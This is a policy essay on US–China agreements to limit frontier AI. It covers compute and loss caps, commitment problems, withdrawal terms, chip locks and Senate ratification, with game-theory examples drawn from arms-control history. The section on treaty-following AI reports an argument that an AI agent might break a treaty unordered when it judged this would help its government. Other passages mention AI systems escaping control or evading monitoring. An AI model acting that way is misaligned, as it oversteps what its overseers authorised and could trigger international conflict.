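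OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing limits on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. This would account for better algorithms, which lower the loss without extra computation. But Kaplan objects that such a limit leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone could also encourage developers to use more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

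Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would instead limit all the computation a company spends on making AI more capable, by any method. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress, because companies would relabel their projects to escape the limit. Such a limit is harder to evade than a cap on one training run, but it would not hold AI abilities constant either, since better algorithms would still get more from the same computation.

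Limits on measured abilities address the danger most directly. Anthropic proposes combining tests of what models can do, how well they evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models they perform. But tests become obsolete too. Ho and colleagues observe that models reach the top of most benchmarks within years or even months, so a treaty based on test scores would need people to keep writing new tests.

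### Rules that can keep up

A limit on conduct avoids some of this trouble. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere whatever their size or design, and it has needed no new unit of measurement in more than 60 years. A rule that only humans may decide to launch nuclear weapons would apply equally to weak and strong AI models. But the test ban lasted partly because it let both superpowers move their tests underground and keep improving their weapons. A rule about nuclear launches would similarly do little to slow the development of frontier AI.

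Rules on conduct also depend on governments being able to control that conduct. Lamberth and Scharre describe how Germany and Britain at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940 German aircraft hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. An AI system that broke a rule by accident could cause an agreement to collapse in a similar way.

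A treaty can set up a standing technical body to update limits that must change. The 1972 ABM Treaty had a joint commission, and the treaty's negotiators foresaw that lasers or other devices might replace interceptor missiles. They agreed to discuss specific limits on such systems if anyone created them. In 1985 the Reagan administration decided that this wording allowed it to develop and test such systems. The Soviet Union disagreed, and the dispute was still unresolved when Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik. A commission gives experts a place to update the rules, but they can't do so when one government prefers the old wording.

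Short renewable terms make signing early less risky. In the Collingridge example, suppose the government can join a one-year agreement that costs 1 of the 4 units, then renew it only if the technology proves dangerous. This is worth 0.5 × (10 − 4) − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, which beats waiting when *r*, the chance of entrenchment, is above one-sixth instead of two-thirds. The advantage disappears if the other government refuses to renew. A compute cap would also need very short terms, because at a sixfold yearly gain a fixed cap becomes ten times looser in about 15 months. By comparison, SALT I's limits on offensive weapons were to last five years.

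The Montreal Protocol does not expire, and its members can tighten the schedule for a chemical it already covers. The change binds all of them without another round of ratification. They must first try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes most of the developing and most of the developed countries voting. Expert panels review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. In 1987 members planned to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. In 1990 they decided to end it by 2000, and in 1992 developed countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. However, members need an amendment to cover a new group of chemicals, and it binds only the states that ratify it.

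An AI treaty could likewise put its cap in an annex and let experts lower it as algorithms improve. To offset a sixfold yearly gain, they would have to cut a cap of 10²⁶ operations to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two and a half years. At the chip speed in Scher and Thiergart's method, about 160 chips could complete a run of that size in 200 days, compared with about 14,500 for the original cap, so inspectors would have to watch far smaller sites. The experts would also need to know the rate of progress, which companies have commercial reasons to hide. If they assumed a threefold yearly gain but the actual gain was sixfold, the cap would still become almost six times looser over the same period.

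The main objection to adjustable terms is that every adjustment reopens the bargain. A government that reluctantly accepted the first cap can demand a higher one at the next review, or ask for looser chip controls in return for its vote. The ozone treaty had less trouble with renegotiation because manufacturers could sell substitutes and no member feared that a rival would gain a military advantage. It also has nearly 200 members, so a majority can outvote a few objectors, which would be impossible in a treaty between only the United States and China.

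The treaty's rule for deadlocks would therefore matter as much as its initial cap. If the old cap stays in place whenever the two governments disagree, the one that wants a looser limit only has to block every change, because better algorithms will loosen the limit in practice. If the cap instead falls each year by an agreed factor unless both vote to stop it, that government needs the other's vote to avoid the cuts. The second rule protects the treaty's purpose better, but it is harder to agree on at the start, because each government must accept future cuts without knowing how good its own algorithms will be. A government that later regrets the schedule may also leave the treaty.

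## Commitment problems

Governments can usually withdraw from a treaty and can always break it. A commitment problem arises when both sides favor a deal today but know that one of them will have good reason to abandon it later.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon distinguishes commitment problems from the bluffing that makes negotiators misread each other. Two governments can have a commitment problem even if they know each other's strength and aims exactly. Fearon's example is two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight face to face. They can't settle on peace because neither can convincingly promise not to shoot first. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because whoever is killed can't retaliate.

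A shift in power can also create a commitment problem. A declining state may go to war while it is still strong because it fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival has grown. The rival would promise moderation to avoid that war, but it cannot bind itself to keep the promise. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because Finnish leaders expected Stalin to use them to press for more concessions. Fearon suggests that Stalin's inability to commit not to do so may have contributed to a war that both countries wanted to avoid.

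Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that these cases share one mechanism, in which bargaining breaks down when power shifts in one step by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100 units a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it. The rising state has a 30% chance of winning a war today and will have a 70% chance next year.

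- By fighting now, the declining state can expect 0.7 × 80 = 56 units a year.
- If it waits, the rising state will be able to expect 56 by fighting, so the declining state can keep at most 44.

If the declining state cares enough about the future, it fights now, although a permanent 60–40 split in its favour would leave both states better off than war. If the rising state's chance of winning grew to only 50%, the declining state could later keep as many as 60 units, and peace would be possible.

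In an AI race, the country that is behind may see itself as the declining state, because it expects the leader's next systems to be overwhelming. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to this situation and concludes that commitment problems add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. Commitment problems can also undermine a peaceful bargain. A leader might offer to share the benefits of its AI if the follower stops racing, but *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on international law, points out that the follower could not enforce this promise once the gap in power became very large.

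### Why catching a violator may not be enough

A repeated game shows why even perfect monitoring doesn't remove the problem. Two governments have agreed to limit AI, and each decides every year whether to comply. In this illustrative example, each receives 3 units a year while both comply. A government that breaks the deal receives 5 units that year, because it races while the other holds back. The other government sees the breach and stops complying, so from the next year both race and each receives 1 unit a year.

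The result depends on the discount factor *d*, which is the value today of one unit a year from now. A government with a *d* of 0.9 cares almost as much about next year as about this one, while a leader who expects to lose office soon may have a much lower *d*. Complying forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*), so compliance is rational when

3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*),

which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/2. The violator gains 2 units once and loses 2 in every later year, so only a very impatient government would break the deal.

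Now suppose that a year's head start can bring a lasting lead. With probability *p*, the violator gets so far ahead that it receives 6 units in every later year. Otherwise both race as before. On average, each year after the breach is then worth 6*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 5*p*, and the condition for compliance becomes

*d* ≥ 2/(4 − 5*p*).

| Chance of a lasting lead (*p*) | Average yearly payoff after a breach | Lowest *d* at which compliance is rational |
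|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 3 | None below 1 |

When *p* reaches 0.4, a government that breaks the deal gets as much on average in later years as it would have by complying. It also keeps the extra 2 units from the first year, so breaking the deal is the better choice no matter how patient the government is.

More inspectors could not change the result of this game, because monitoring is already perfect and detecting a breach does not undo it. In practice, monitoring can still help by giving the other side time to act before a lead becomes permanent, which lowers *p*. Inspectors may give months of warning if they spot a data centre under construction, but only weeks if the owner of an existing one switches it to a forbidden training run. Better algorithms shorten the warning further.

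Nobody knows the true value of *p* for AI. Leaders will decide whether to sign based on what they believe it is, and each also has to worry about what the other believes.

### A longer future also makes bargaining harder

More patient governments are better at keeping agreements, but they may take longer to reach them. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argues that governments must settle on terms before they can enforce them. If they expect a treaty to last for decades, each has more reason to hold out for better terms.

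Suppose two treaties are possible, one favouring each country. Compared with having no treaty, a country gains 6 units a year from the treaty that favours it and 5 from the other. While it holds out, it forgoes the 5 units a year it would get by conceding. If its rival concedes first, it gains 1 extra unit a year permanently, which is worth 1/*r* today at a discount rate of *r*. The expected gain from waiting equals the loss when the rival concedes at a rate of 5*r* a year.

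At a discount rate of 10%, each country concedes at a rate of 0.5 a year, so the average wait for agreement is one year. Fearon puts the chance of agreement within that year at about 63%. If both governments are more patient and discount the future by only 2%, the same reasoning gives an average wait of five years and an 18% chance of agreement in the first year. These are the slowest results the model allows. When governments can compromise instead of choosing between two fixed treaties, bargaining theory gives no clear answer.

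World trade talks fit the argument fairly well. In 1967, governments made the key concessions of one round only just before the American negotiators' authority expired. In the largest round of the following decades, the United States and the European Community let three such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. According to Fearon, they bargained so hard because they expected the agreement to bind them.

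Case studies of negotiations often find that governments argued over terms and worried little about cheating. Fearon warns that this finding may be misleading, because governments that expect a deal to collapse rarely begin serious talks. They may instead discuss how to make enforcement possible, or sign something vague for political reasons. The US-China dialogue on AI looks much like this kind of diplomacy, although a lack of political will would explain it equally well.

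Fearon also treats the fear of relative gains as a commitment problem, because the leading state worries about what the follower will do with its new strength. If the follower could commit to never exploiting that strength, the leading state could accept a deal. Tingley adds that when one side expects to grow stronger, war can even become more likely if the two sides are more likely to keep dealing with each other, because the declining side then has more to lose in the future.

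### What happened after states withdrew

In December 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. He said the country needed "freedom and flexibility" to build missile defences, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. He gave the six months' notice the treaty required, so the withdrawal was legal.

Russia had warned that American missile defences would start a new arms race (Congressional Research Service, *National Missile Defense*, 2002), but its first response was mild. On 14 June 2002, a day after the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect, Moscow said it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which would have limited each country to 3,500 deployed long-range warheads and banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, calls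 the announcement more symbolic than substantive. START II had never entered into force, and the two presidents had signed a replacement three weeks earlier. But the replacement did not ban MIRVs, so Russia could keep old missiles that START II would have eliminated.

The stronger response came much later, in March 2018, when President Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal, according to TASS's *Russia makes rapid headway in making new strategic weapons*. The Arms Control Association's *New Russian Weapons Raise Arms Race Fears* lists a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an undersea drone among them. Putin had an interest in blaming Washington for weapons that his military may have wanted anyway. But if the treaty had still restricted missile defences, Russia would have had less reason to develop ways around them.

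The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a clearer case of a commitment that did not last despite good verification. Iran accepted limits on uranium enrichment and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief, and international inspectors repeatedly reported that it was keeping to the limits. President Donald Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored the sanctions, objecting that important limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles. President Barack Obama had made the deal without the Senate, so it was easy to leave, and nobody could guarantee that a later president would keep the sanctions off. Iran began exceeding the limits about a year after the withdrawal, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, when the deal allowed only 3.67%.

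The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in August 2019, after five years of complaints had failed to bring Russia back into compliance. In 2014 it said that Russia had tested a banned ground-launched cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729, and Russia went on to deploy it. NATO governments supported the American finding. Russia replied that the missile's range was below the treaty's limit of 500 kilometres and that American launchers in Romania broke the rules.

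Putin told Russia's parliament that the American accusations were "far-fetched", according to a translation carried by Johnson's Russia List. He said Washington should have admitted that it wanted to leave the treaty because other countries were building the kind of missiles it banned. China's missiles were one of the American reasons, but that does not excuse Russia's 9M729 missile. Putin also threatened to aim new weapons at the command centres of any American missiles stationed within range of Russia, according to MEMRI, which translates foreign media. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a cruise missile that the treaty would have prohibited.

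### What North Korea says about Libya

Fear of a broken promise can also stop a state from giving up weapons. Libya agreed in 2003 to end its nuclear weapons programme in return for better relations with the West. In 2011 NATO countries intervened in a Libyan uprising, and rebels killed the country's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi.

Soon after the intervention in Libya began, North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's earlier disarmament "an invasion tactic", according to PRI (2011). 38 North's *Libyan Lessons for North Korea* (2011) predicted that anyone in the leadership who still favoured disarmament would now keep quiet. The Arms Control Association's *‘Libya Model’ Upsets Summit Planning* reports that when American officials proposed Libya as a model in 2018, a senior North Korean diplomat called the comparison "absolutely absurd" and accused them of wanting his country to share Libya's fate.

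North Korea has not softened its position since. In September 2026, its foreign minister said that it would keep nuclear weapons "forever" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea slams ‘unrealistic’ calls for denuclearization by US, ROK, Japan*). In November, Kim Jong Un called for more nuclear weapons, days after ignoring an offer from Trump to meet, according to PBS News' *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026).

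North Korea's argument from Libya's fate is reasonable, because a promise of safety is worth much less to a state that has given up the means to punish anyone who breaks it. A country that slowed its AI development in exchange for American assurances could have the same worry. Libya's fate can't explain why North Korea built the bomb, though, since North Korea had already tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009. Libya's example gives the government a convenient excuse for a policy it wanted anyway.

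### Would winning the race be worth it?

Commitment problems would matter less if breaking an AI agreement brought no real advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make this argument about superintelligence in *The Manhattan Trap*. The title refers to proposals for an American crash programme like the Manhattan Project. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions that advocates of such a programme usually make: the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that a race would then be dangerous in three ways.

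1. **War.** A rival that expects to lose everything has reason to attack the project before it is finished. The leader could avoid this if the rival did not understand the danger, but then there would be no race to win. Secrecy is unlikely to work for such a large project. If the rival holds back because it expects to win, the race must be very close, which leaves no time for caution.
2. **Loss of control.** A system that could defeat any army could also defeat the country that built it. A decisive lead would probably require extremely fast progress, which would leave researchers little time to develop ways of controlling the system.
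3. **Concentration of power.** The few people in charge of the system could overpower their own government. The United States might win the race and lose the democracy it was trying to protect.

Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. They illustrate it with these payoffs for each country:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
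| **Country holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Country races** | 2 | 1 |

A country gains nothing by betraying a rival that holds back. If *q* is the chance that the rival will hold back, restraint is better when 10*q* > 2*q* + (1 − *q*), that is, when *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%. Even fairly poor monitoring might provide that much confidence.

The conclusion depends on the low value assigned to racing while the rival holds back. Leaders might instead expect to win and to control what they build. Suppose a lead is worth 15 if the system stays under control and nothing if it doesn't. Any leader who puts the chance of control above two-thirds then values racing against a rival that holds back at more than 10, the value of mutual restraint. A leader who is 90% confident of control values racing at 13.5 and will race even if the rival is certain to comply.

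Katzke and Futerman discuss a version of this objection. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. A government that considers both outcomes equally disastrous will race. A verified agreement could remove this reason to race by lowering the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%. That should satisfy a government that wants only security, but not one that wants the advantage for its own sake. Trump's view that the country leading in AI "wins" suggests he cares about more than avoiding defeat.

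Leaders may also be overconfident that they can control an AI system, because the people best placed to advise them will often be the ones building it, who have careers and money at stake. If two governments estimate the danger differently, the more optimistic one can start a race that the other feels it must join.

### How easy should it be to leave?

Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic promise could change a government's incentives when its survival is at stake. Treaty drafters can at least decide when a member may leave and how much notice it must give.

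| Agreement | Notice required for withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months |
| New START | 3 months |
| ABM Treaty | 6 months |
| START I | 6 months |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | 1 year |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years |

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawing from an agreement to cap training compute. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have joined, but that some country outside the agreement could still become a serious competitor. The recommendation is based on a scenario in which that country obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre for them. The fastest that a frontier data centre has been built is about four months, so a member that gives notice when construction begins would be free of the cap by the time the outsider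 is ready to train.

Finke points out that faster construction would make this period too long. If members could reliably track outsiders' chips, they would have more warning. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would not include a right to withdraw.

The calculation protects a member that needs to leave quickly, but a commitment problem mainly threatens the members that stay. American and Chinese companies already have large data centres, so a departing country would not need to build one. Its developers could prepare their code and data during the four months' notice and begin a forbidden training run the day after it ends. The other side could prepare too, but it would start late if the first had planned its exit in secret, and it would get no notice if the first broke the treaty instead of withdrawing.

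Finke would also end the agreement after five years. In that time, a new organisation would propose conditions under which members could safely relax the cap. These would have to address catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI systems that escape control. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

By Fearon's reasoning, a fixed end date gives governments less reason to fight over a treaty's terms but makes the treaty harder to enforce. In the final year, neither side has future cooperation to lose, so each has reason to start racing before the treaty ends. Because each side expects this, it also has less reason to comply the year before. A possible extension reduces the problem only if both governments think it is likely.

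States could still leave an AI treaty that gave them no right to withdraw. Under the general law of treaties, a state can sometimes leave because circumstances have changed fundamentally. The other parties may dispute its reasons, but their objections may have little effect. North Korea has nuclear weapons even though many governments don't recognise its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

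### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a commitment device that earlier arms negotiators did not have. Governments will increasingly use AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, for military, intelligence and economic work. Two states could agree to use only agents that follow instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. If a president ordered these agents to help conceal a training run in violation of the treaty, they would refuse.

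Designing AI agents to follow treaties could be valuable because obedient agents would otherwise make cheating easier. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that an AI agent may have no moral objection to an illegal order, is less likely than a human official to tell the press, and doesn't fear prison or foreign sanctions. It might even break a treaty without an order if it judged that this would help its government. Other countries could not tell whether anyone had ordered the violation and would probably assume that the government had.

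If AI agents did most of the work of developing new models, their refusal to help could also slow a breakout. In the repeated game, a slower breakout would reduce both the immediate gain from a breach and the chance of a lasting lead.

But each government would have to know that all of the other's agents were built this way. Checking this could require access to some of the other government's most secret systems, which would again risk inspectors learning too much. A government that controls a model can also retrain it, replace it or give the forbidden work to people. Hackers might get around the restriction, and developers can't yet make AI systems reliably obey any set of rules. The proposal also focuses on agents that states use, although private companies do most frontier AI development.

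The agents would also need to interpret the treaty. American and Soviet leaders could not agree on what counted as a "laboratory" test, and two countries' agents might also disagree about such a word. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that states could write special rules of interpretation or set up a body to settle disputes. Either would help, but the states would have to negotiate it first.

### Shared power to halt computing

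Governments could also give each other the means to stop a breakout. Finke mentions proposals in which members of an agreement hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them can halt AI development by withholding its key. In one possible design, advanced chips would stop running large training jobs unless they received digital permission from both countries every few weeks. A government that broke the cap would then lose the computing power it needed to turn the breach into a lasting lead.

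This addresses the commitment problem more directly than inspections do, because it can interrupt a breach as well as reveal it. But it would be hard to build. Millions of existing chips lack such a lock, and a government could try to remove the lock from any chip it physically possesses. China, which is developing its own chips to escape dependence on American ones, would have to install locks that Washington could use. Finke hopes such infrastructure will exist one day but assumes it won't when recommending exit terms.

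A government could abuse the power to halt a rival's computing. During a crisis over Taiwan, for example, either government might withhold its key to gain an advantage. In the repeated game, mutual compliance is worth 2 units a year more than a race. If a country would lose 50 units in a wrongful shutdown, shared keys would leave it worse off if it expected such shutdowns more often than about once every 25 years. Negotiators could reduce the harm by applying the locks only to the largest training sites and exempting hospitals, banks and military systems. They could also require several neutral countries to approve a shutdown, although that would slow the response to a real breach.

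### Threats of retaliation

A threat of punishment could make breaking the deal less attractive. In the repeated game with *p* at 0.4, sanctions that reduce the violator's payoff by 1 unit in every later year would make compliance rational for any government with a *d* of at least 0.67. But a country with an overwhelming lead in AI, the outcome that worries the other side most, might be able to ignore sanctions. If sanctions reduce the violator's payoff only when it fails to gain a lasting lead, *d* must be at least 0.77 for compliance to be rational.

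Some people propose force instead. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that violates an international ban. Katzke and Futerman think that such enforcement would rarely be necessary, because leaders who understood the danger of war would not start a race. Their argument again assumes that leaders do not expect to win quickly.

A threat of force also has a commitment problem. Before a breach, a government has a strong incentive to say that it will attack. Afterwards, it must decide whether to bomb a nuclear-armed country, perhaps on uncertain evidence, and a rival may reasonably expect it to back down. Fearon makes a similar point about declining states, which would not need to fight now if they could commit to fighting later rather than accepting a stronger rival's demands. A government can make its threat more believable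 by preparing to carry it out automatically, but then a false alarm could start the war that the treaty was supposed to prevent.

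## Ratification and partisan obstruction

Leaders who have agreed on an AI treaty still have to win approval for it at home. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes this as a two-level game. A leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and with legislators, ministries and interest groups at another, and any agreement has to satisfy both. Putnam calls the set of deals a country would approve its "win-set". Two countries can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

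In the compute-cap example, country A's president would accept a cap as low as 2, and country B's leader would accept one as high as 6. Suppose A's president also needs the consent of a legislature that dislikes limits.

| Lowest cap A's legislature will approve | Possible deals | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 to 6 | None |
| 5 | 5 to 6 | A's president can credibly refuse anything lower, and gets better terms |
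| 7 | None | The talks fail, although both leaders wanted a deal |

A reluctant legislature helps its president in negotiations, up to a point. During talks on returning the Panama Canal, the American secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. But governments often misjudge each other's politics. Putnam found that negotiators at a 1978 economic summit were usually wrong about what was happening inside the other governments.

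A leader may also make a sincere promise and then lose the ratification vote at home. Putnam calls this involuntary defection. Inspectors can't prevent it, and a government worried about it will ask for better terms in advance.

Division among legislators sometimes makes an international agreement easier to reach. Suppose 45% of legislators would accept a compute cap but not a ban on publishing dangerous models, another 45% would accept the ban but not the cap, and 10% would accept either. Either proposal could then pass under majority rule with 55% of the votes, so the president could sign whichever one the other country preferred. But if approval takes two-thirds, both proposals fail.

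### The two-thirds rule

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so a treaty needs 65 votes when 97 senators take part. Senators can attach conditions, but if these change the treaty's terms, the other country has to agree again. Senate leaders can also leave a treaty without a vote indefinitely, because treaties, unlike bills, do not lapse when a new Congress begins. Jimmy Carter complained in his memoirs, which Putnam quotes, that because a small group could block treaties, "many treaties are never considered for ratification".

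The Senate's record on major nuclear treaties differs sharply by the party of the president who signed them. The percentages below cover only senators who voted.

| Treaty | Signed by | Senate vote | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Nixon (Republican) | 88–2 | 98% | 98% |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter (Democrat) | No vote | | |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Reagan (Republican) | 93–5 | 98% | 91% |
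| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Clinton (Democrat) | 48–51 | 100% | 7% |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | George W. Bush (Republican) | 95–0 | 100% | 100% |
| New START, 2010 | Obama (Democrat) | 71–26 | 100% | 33% |

### Three treaties that Democrats signed

Carter signed SALT II in June 1979. Democrats controlled the Senate, but some of them distrusted the treaty. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) follows his search for a senator whose support would reassure the others. Henry Jackson, a Democrat with great influence on defence, compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Senate Republican leader, was thinking of running for president and came out against the treaty.

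Carter's aides then turned to Sam Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia whom colleagues trusted on military matters. Nunn wanted the defence budget to grow by at least 4 to 5% a year after inflation, while Carter had asked for 3%. Carter resisted at first, then announced an increase of about 4% on 12 December.

By then, events had made it harder to win support for the treaty. In August the American government revealed that a Soviet brigade was in Cuba, and in November Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee still approved the treaty by nine votes to six. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late December, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, and the Senate never held one.

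Kreps and colleagues cite the political scientist Dan Caldwell's judgement that the Senate would have approved SALT II in the second half of August. Nobody can check this, but about ten days before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Nunn and 18 other senators were still writing to Carter about American military decline. Carter may therefore not have had the votes even without the invasion. Both superpowers nevertheless said they would observe the treaty's main limits, and the United States did so until 1986.

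The test ban failed more completely. Bill Clinton sent it to the Senate in 1997, and Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, held it up for two years while demanding votes on other treaties first. Democrats kept calling for a vote, and at the end of September 1999 the Republican leader, Trent Lott, suddenly offered one within two weeks. The Democrats accepted, then discovered they would lose. Sixty-two senators, including more than a dozen Republicans, signed a letter asking for a delay, but the leaders could not agree on terms for one. On 13 October the treaty fell 19 votes short of the 67 it needed. According to Bower (2008), observers considered the vote the worst foreign policy defeat of Clinton's presidency.

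Barack Obama signed New START in April 2010 and needed at least nine Republican votes in the Senate to ratify it. His officials concentrated on Jon Kyl, the deputy Republican leader, and contacted him at least 30 times. In May Obama promised $80 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons and the plants that maintain them. After Republicans gained seats in the November elections, he added $4.1 billion, but Kyl still withdrew his support.

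Obama kept offering the money and won over another Republican, Bob Corker. Former secretaries of state who had served the previous five Republican presidents also endorsed the treaty. The Senate approved it on 22 December, two weeks before a new Senate with five more Republicans took office. Obama agreed that some modernisation was necessary, so not all of the $85 billion was a concession to win ratification, but he said that he had gone beyond what he would have preferred.

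### How to recognise partisan obstruction

A senator who votes against a treaty may be acting from a belief that it is dangerous, a desire to deny the president a success, or both. Kreps and colleagues show that in their model a very hawkish senator and a very partisan one behave the same way, so one cannot infer the motive from the vote alone.

One test of partisan obstruction is whether a senator would support the same text from a president of their own party. The closest real comparison is between the Moscow Treaty, signed by George W. Bush, a Republican, and New START, signed by Barack Obama, a Democrat. Both limited deployed long-range warheads without requiring the countries to destroy them. The Moscow Treaty had no inspections of its own, and John Kerry said it was as "flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered", but no senator voted against it. New START included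 new inspections, yet two-thirds of voting Republicans opposed it.

That looks partly like partisanship, but circumstances had also changed. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, and the older inspections that the Moscow Treaty relied on had expired. Some Republicans also distrusted Obama because he wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Senator Jeff Sessions argued that a president with that aim could not negotiate effectively, which is an objection to the negotiator rather than to the treaty's text.

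The records of individual senators are more informative. Helms voted against the INF Treaty, which Ronald Reagan had signed, so party loyalty alone probably does not explain his opposition to the test ban. Jackson opposed a president of his own party over SALT II. Richard Lugar, a Republican who had supported many arms control treaties and would later support New START, voted against the test ban after arguing that it could not be effectively verified.

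Private documents can also help. In May 1979, two White House aides wrote that Baker had "his eyes . . . firmly on 1980", the year of the next presidential election, although this is only his opponents' view of him.

How a senator responds after a president meets his demand is another clue to whether his objection was partisan. Kyl obtained most of the modernisation money he had asked for and still opposed New START. He may have wanted to defeat Obama, or doubted that later budgets would contain the money. The evidence on the rejection of the test ban is also mixed. Lott's timetable left little room for hearings and suited those who wanted Clinton to lose, but six former defence secretaries, who no longer had elections to win, also opposed the treaty.

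### Why doves pay more

Kreps and colleagues set out to explain why Democratic presidents have such trouble getting treaties ratified when those treaties resemble Republican ones. They built a mathematical model of ratification and compared SALT I with SALT II, and the Moscow Treaty with New START.

In the model, a country spends a share *m* of its resources on its military and its rival spends a share *n*. A politician's payoff is

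(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *n*).

The first part is what remains for civilian uses. The second is the country's share of some international prize, such as influence, and *g* measures how much the politician values it. Hawks have a higher *g* than doves. Suppose, for illustration, that both countries spend 20% and a treaty would cut this to 15%.

| Outcome | Dove (*g* = 0.5) | Hawk (*g* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
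| No treaty | 1.050 | 1.300 |
| Both countries cut | 1.100 | 1.350 |
| The rival cheats and only this country cuts | 1.064 | 1.279 |

A dovish leader gains from the treaty even if the rival cheats, because for a dove the savings outweigh the lost influence. A hawkish leader gains only if the rival complies. Senators can therefore infer that a hawk who signs expects compliance, but they can't infer this about a dove.

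A dovish president needs someone else to vouch for the treaty. Most senators lack the time to study one. Lawton Chiles, a Democrat from Florida, said of SALT, "It hurts your head." Senators look instead to a specialist such as Nunn, who is often more hawkish than they are and can ask for military spending in areas the treaty doesn't restrict in return for an endorsement. The endorsement is still informative when everyone knows that the president made concessions to get it, because a specialist who expected the rival to cheat would demand much larger concessions.

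The cases fit the model reasonably well. Richard Nixon also made payments, including money for a new submarine and a new bomber, but Henry Kissinger later said the administration had been "determined to do" these things anyway. Carter and Obama had to offer more than they wanted. But four treaties are a small sample, and party was not the only difference between them. Relations with Moscow were fairly good when Nixon and Bush sought approval, but they worsened sharply during the SALT II debate, and Russia's 2008 invasion of Georgia had raised doubts before New START. The model also assumes that the specialist is well informed and honest about the rival. Perkovich quotes Senator Stuart Symington, who complained in 1972 that the Nixon administration was using the arms talks to "sandbag the Congress" into buying more weapons. A hawkish president may therefore need to offer less to get a treaty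 approved, but may willingly use it as an excuse for spending.

For AI, the equivalent concessions could be money for military AI, subsidies for data centres or tighter controls on chip exports to China, but these might undermine the treaty. Russia did not object to the spending that Obama promised, but China would have reason to object if a president won support for a compute cap by promising a large increase in American computing power, which would make breakout easier. The model omits this problem because it assumes that the foreign country accepts whatever the president promises at home.

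Because Donald Trump is hostile to limits on AI, senators would find his signature on an AI treaty unusually persuasive. They would find it less persuasive if they suspected he had accepted a weak treaty in exchange for Chinese purchases of soybeans.

### Ways around the Senate

| Form | Approval needed in the United States | How a later government could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | A president gives notice, in practice without asking the Senate |
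| Agreement that Congress approves | Majorities in both houses | A president gives notice, but any related laws remain until Congress repeals them |
| Executive agreement | None, if existing law gives the president enough authority | A president drops it |
| Political declaration | None, because it has no legal force | Any government ignores it |
| Parallel laws | An ordinary law in each country | Congress repeals the American law, or officials stop enforcing it |

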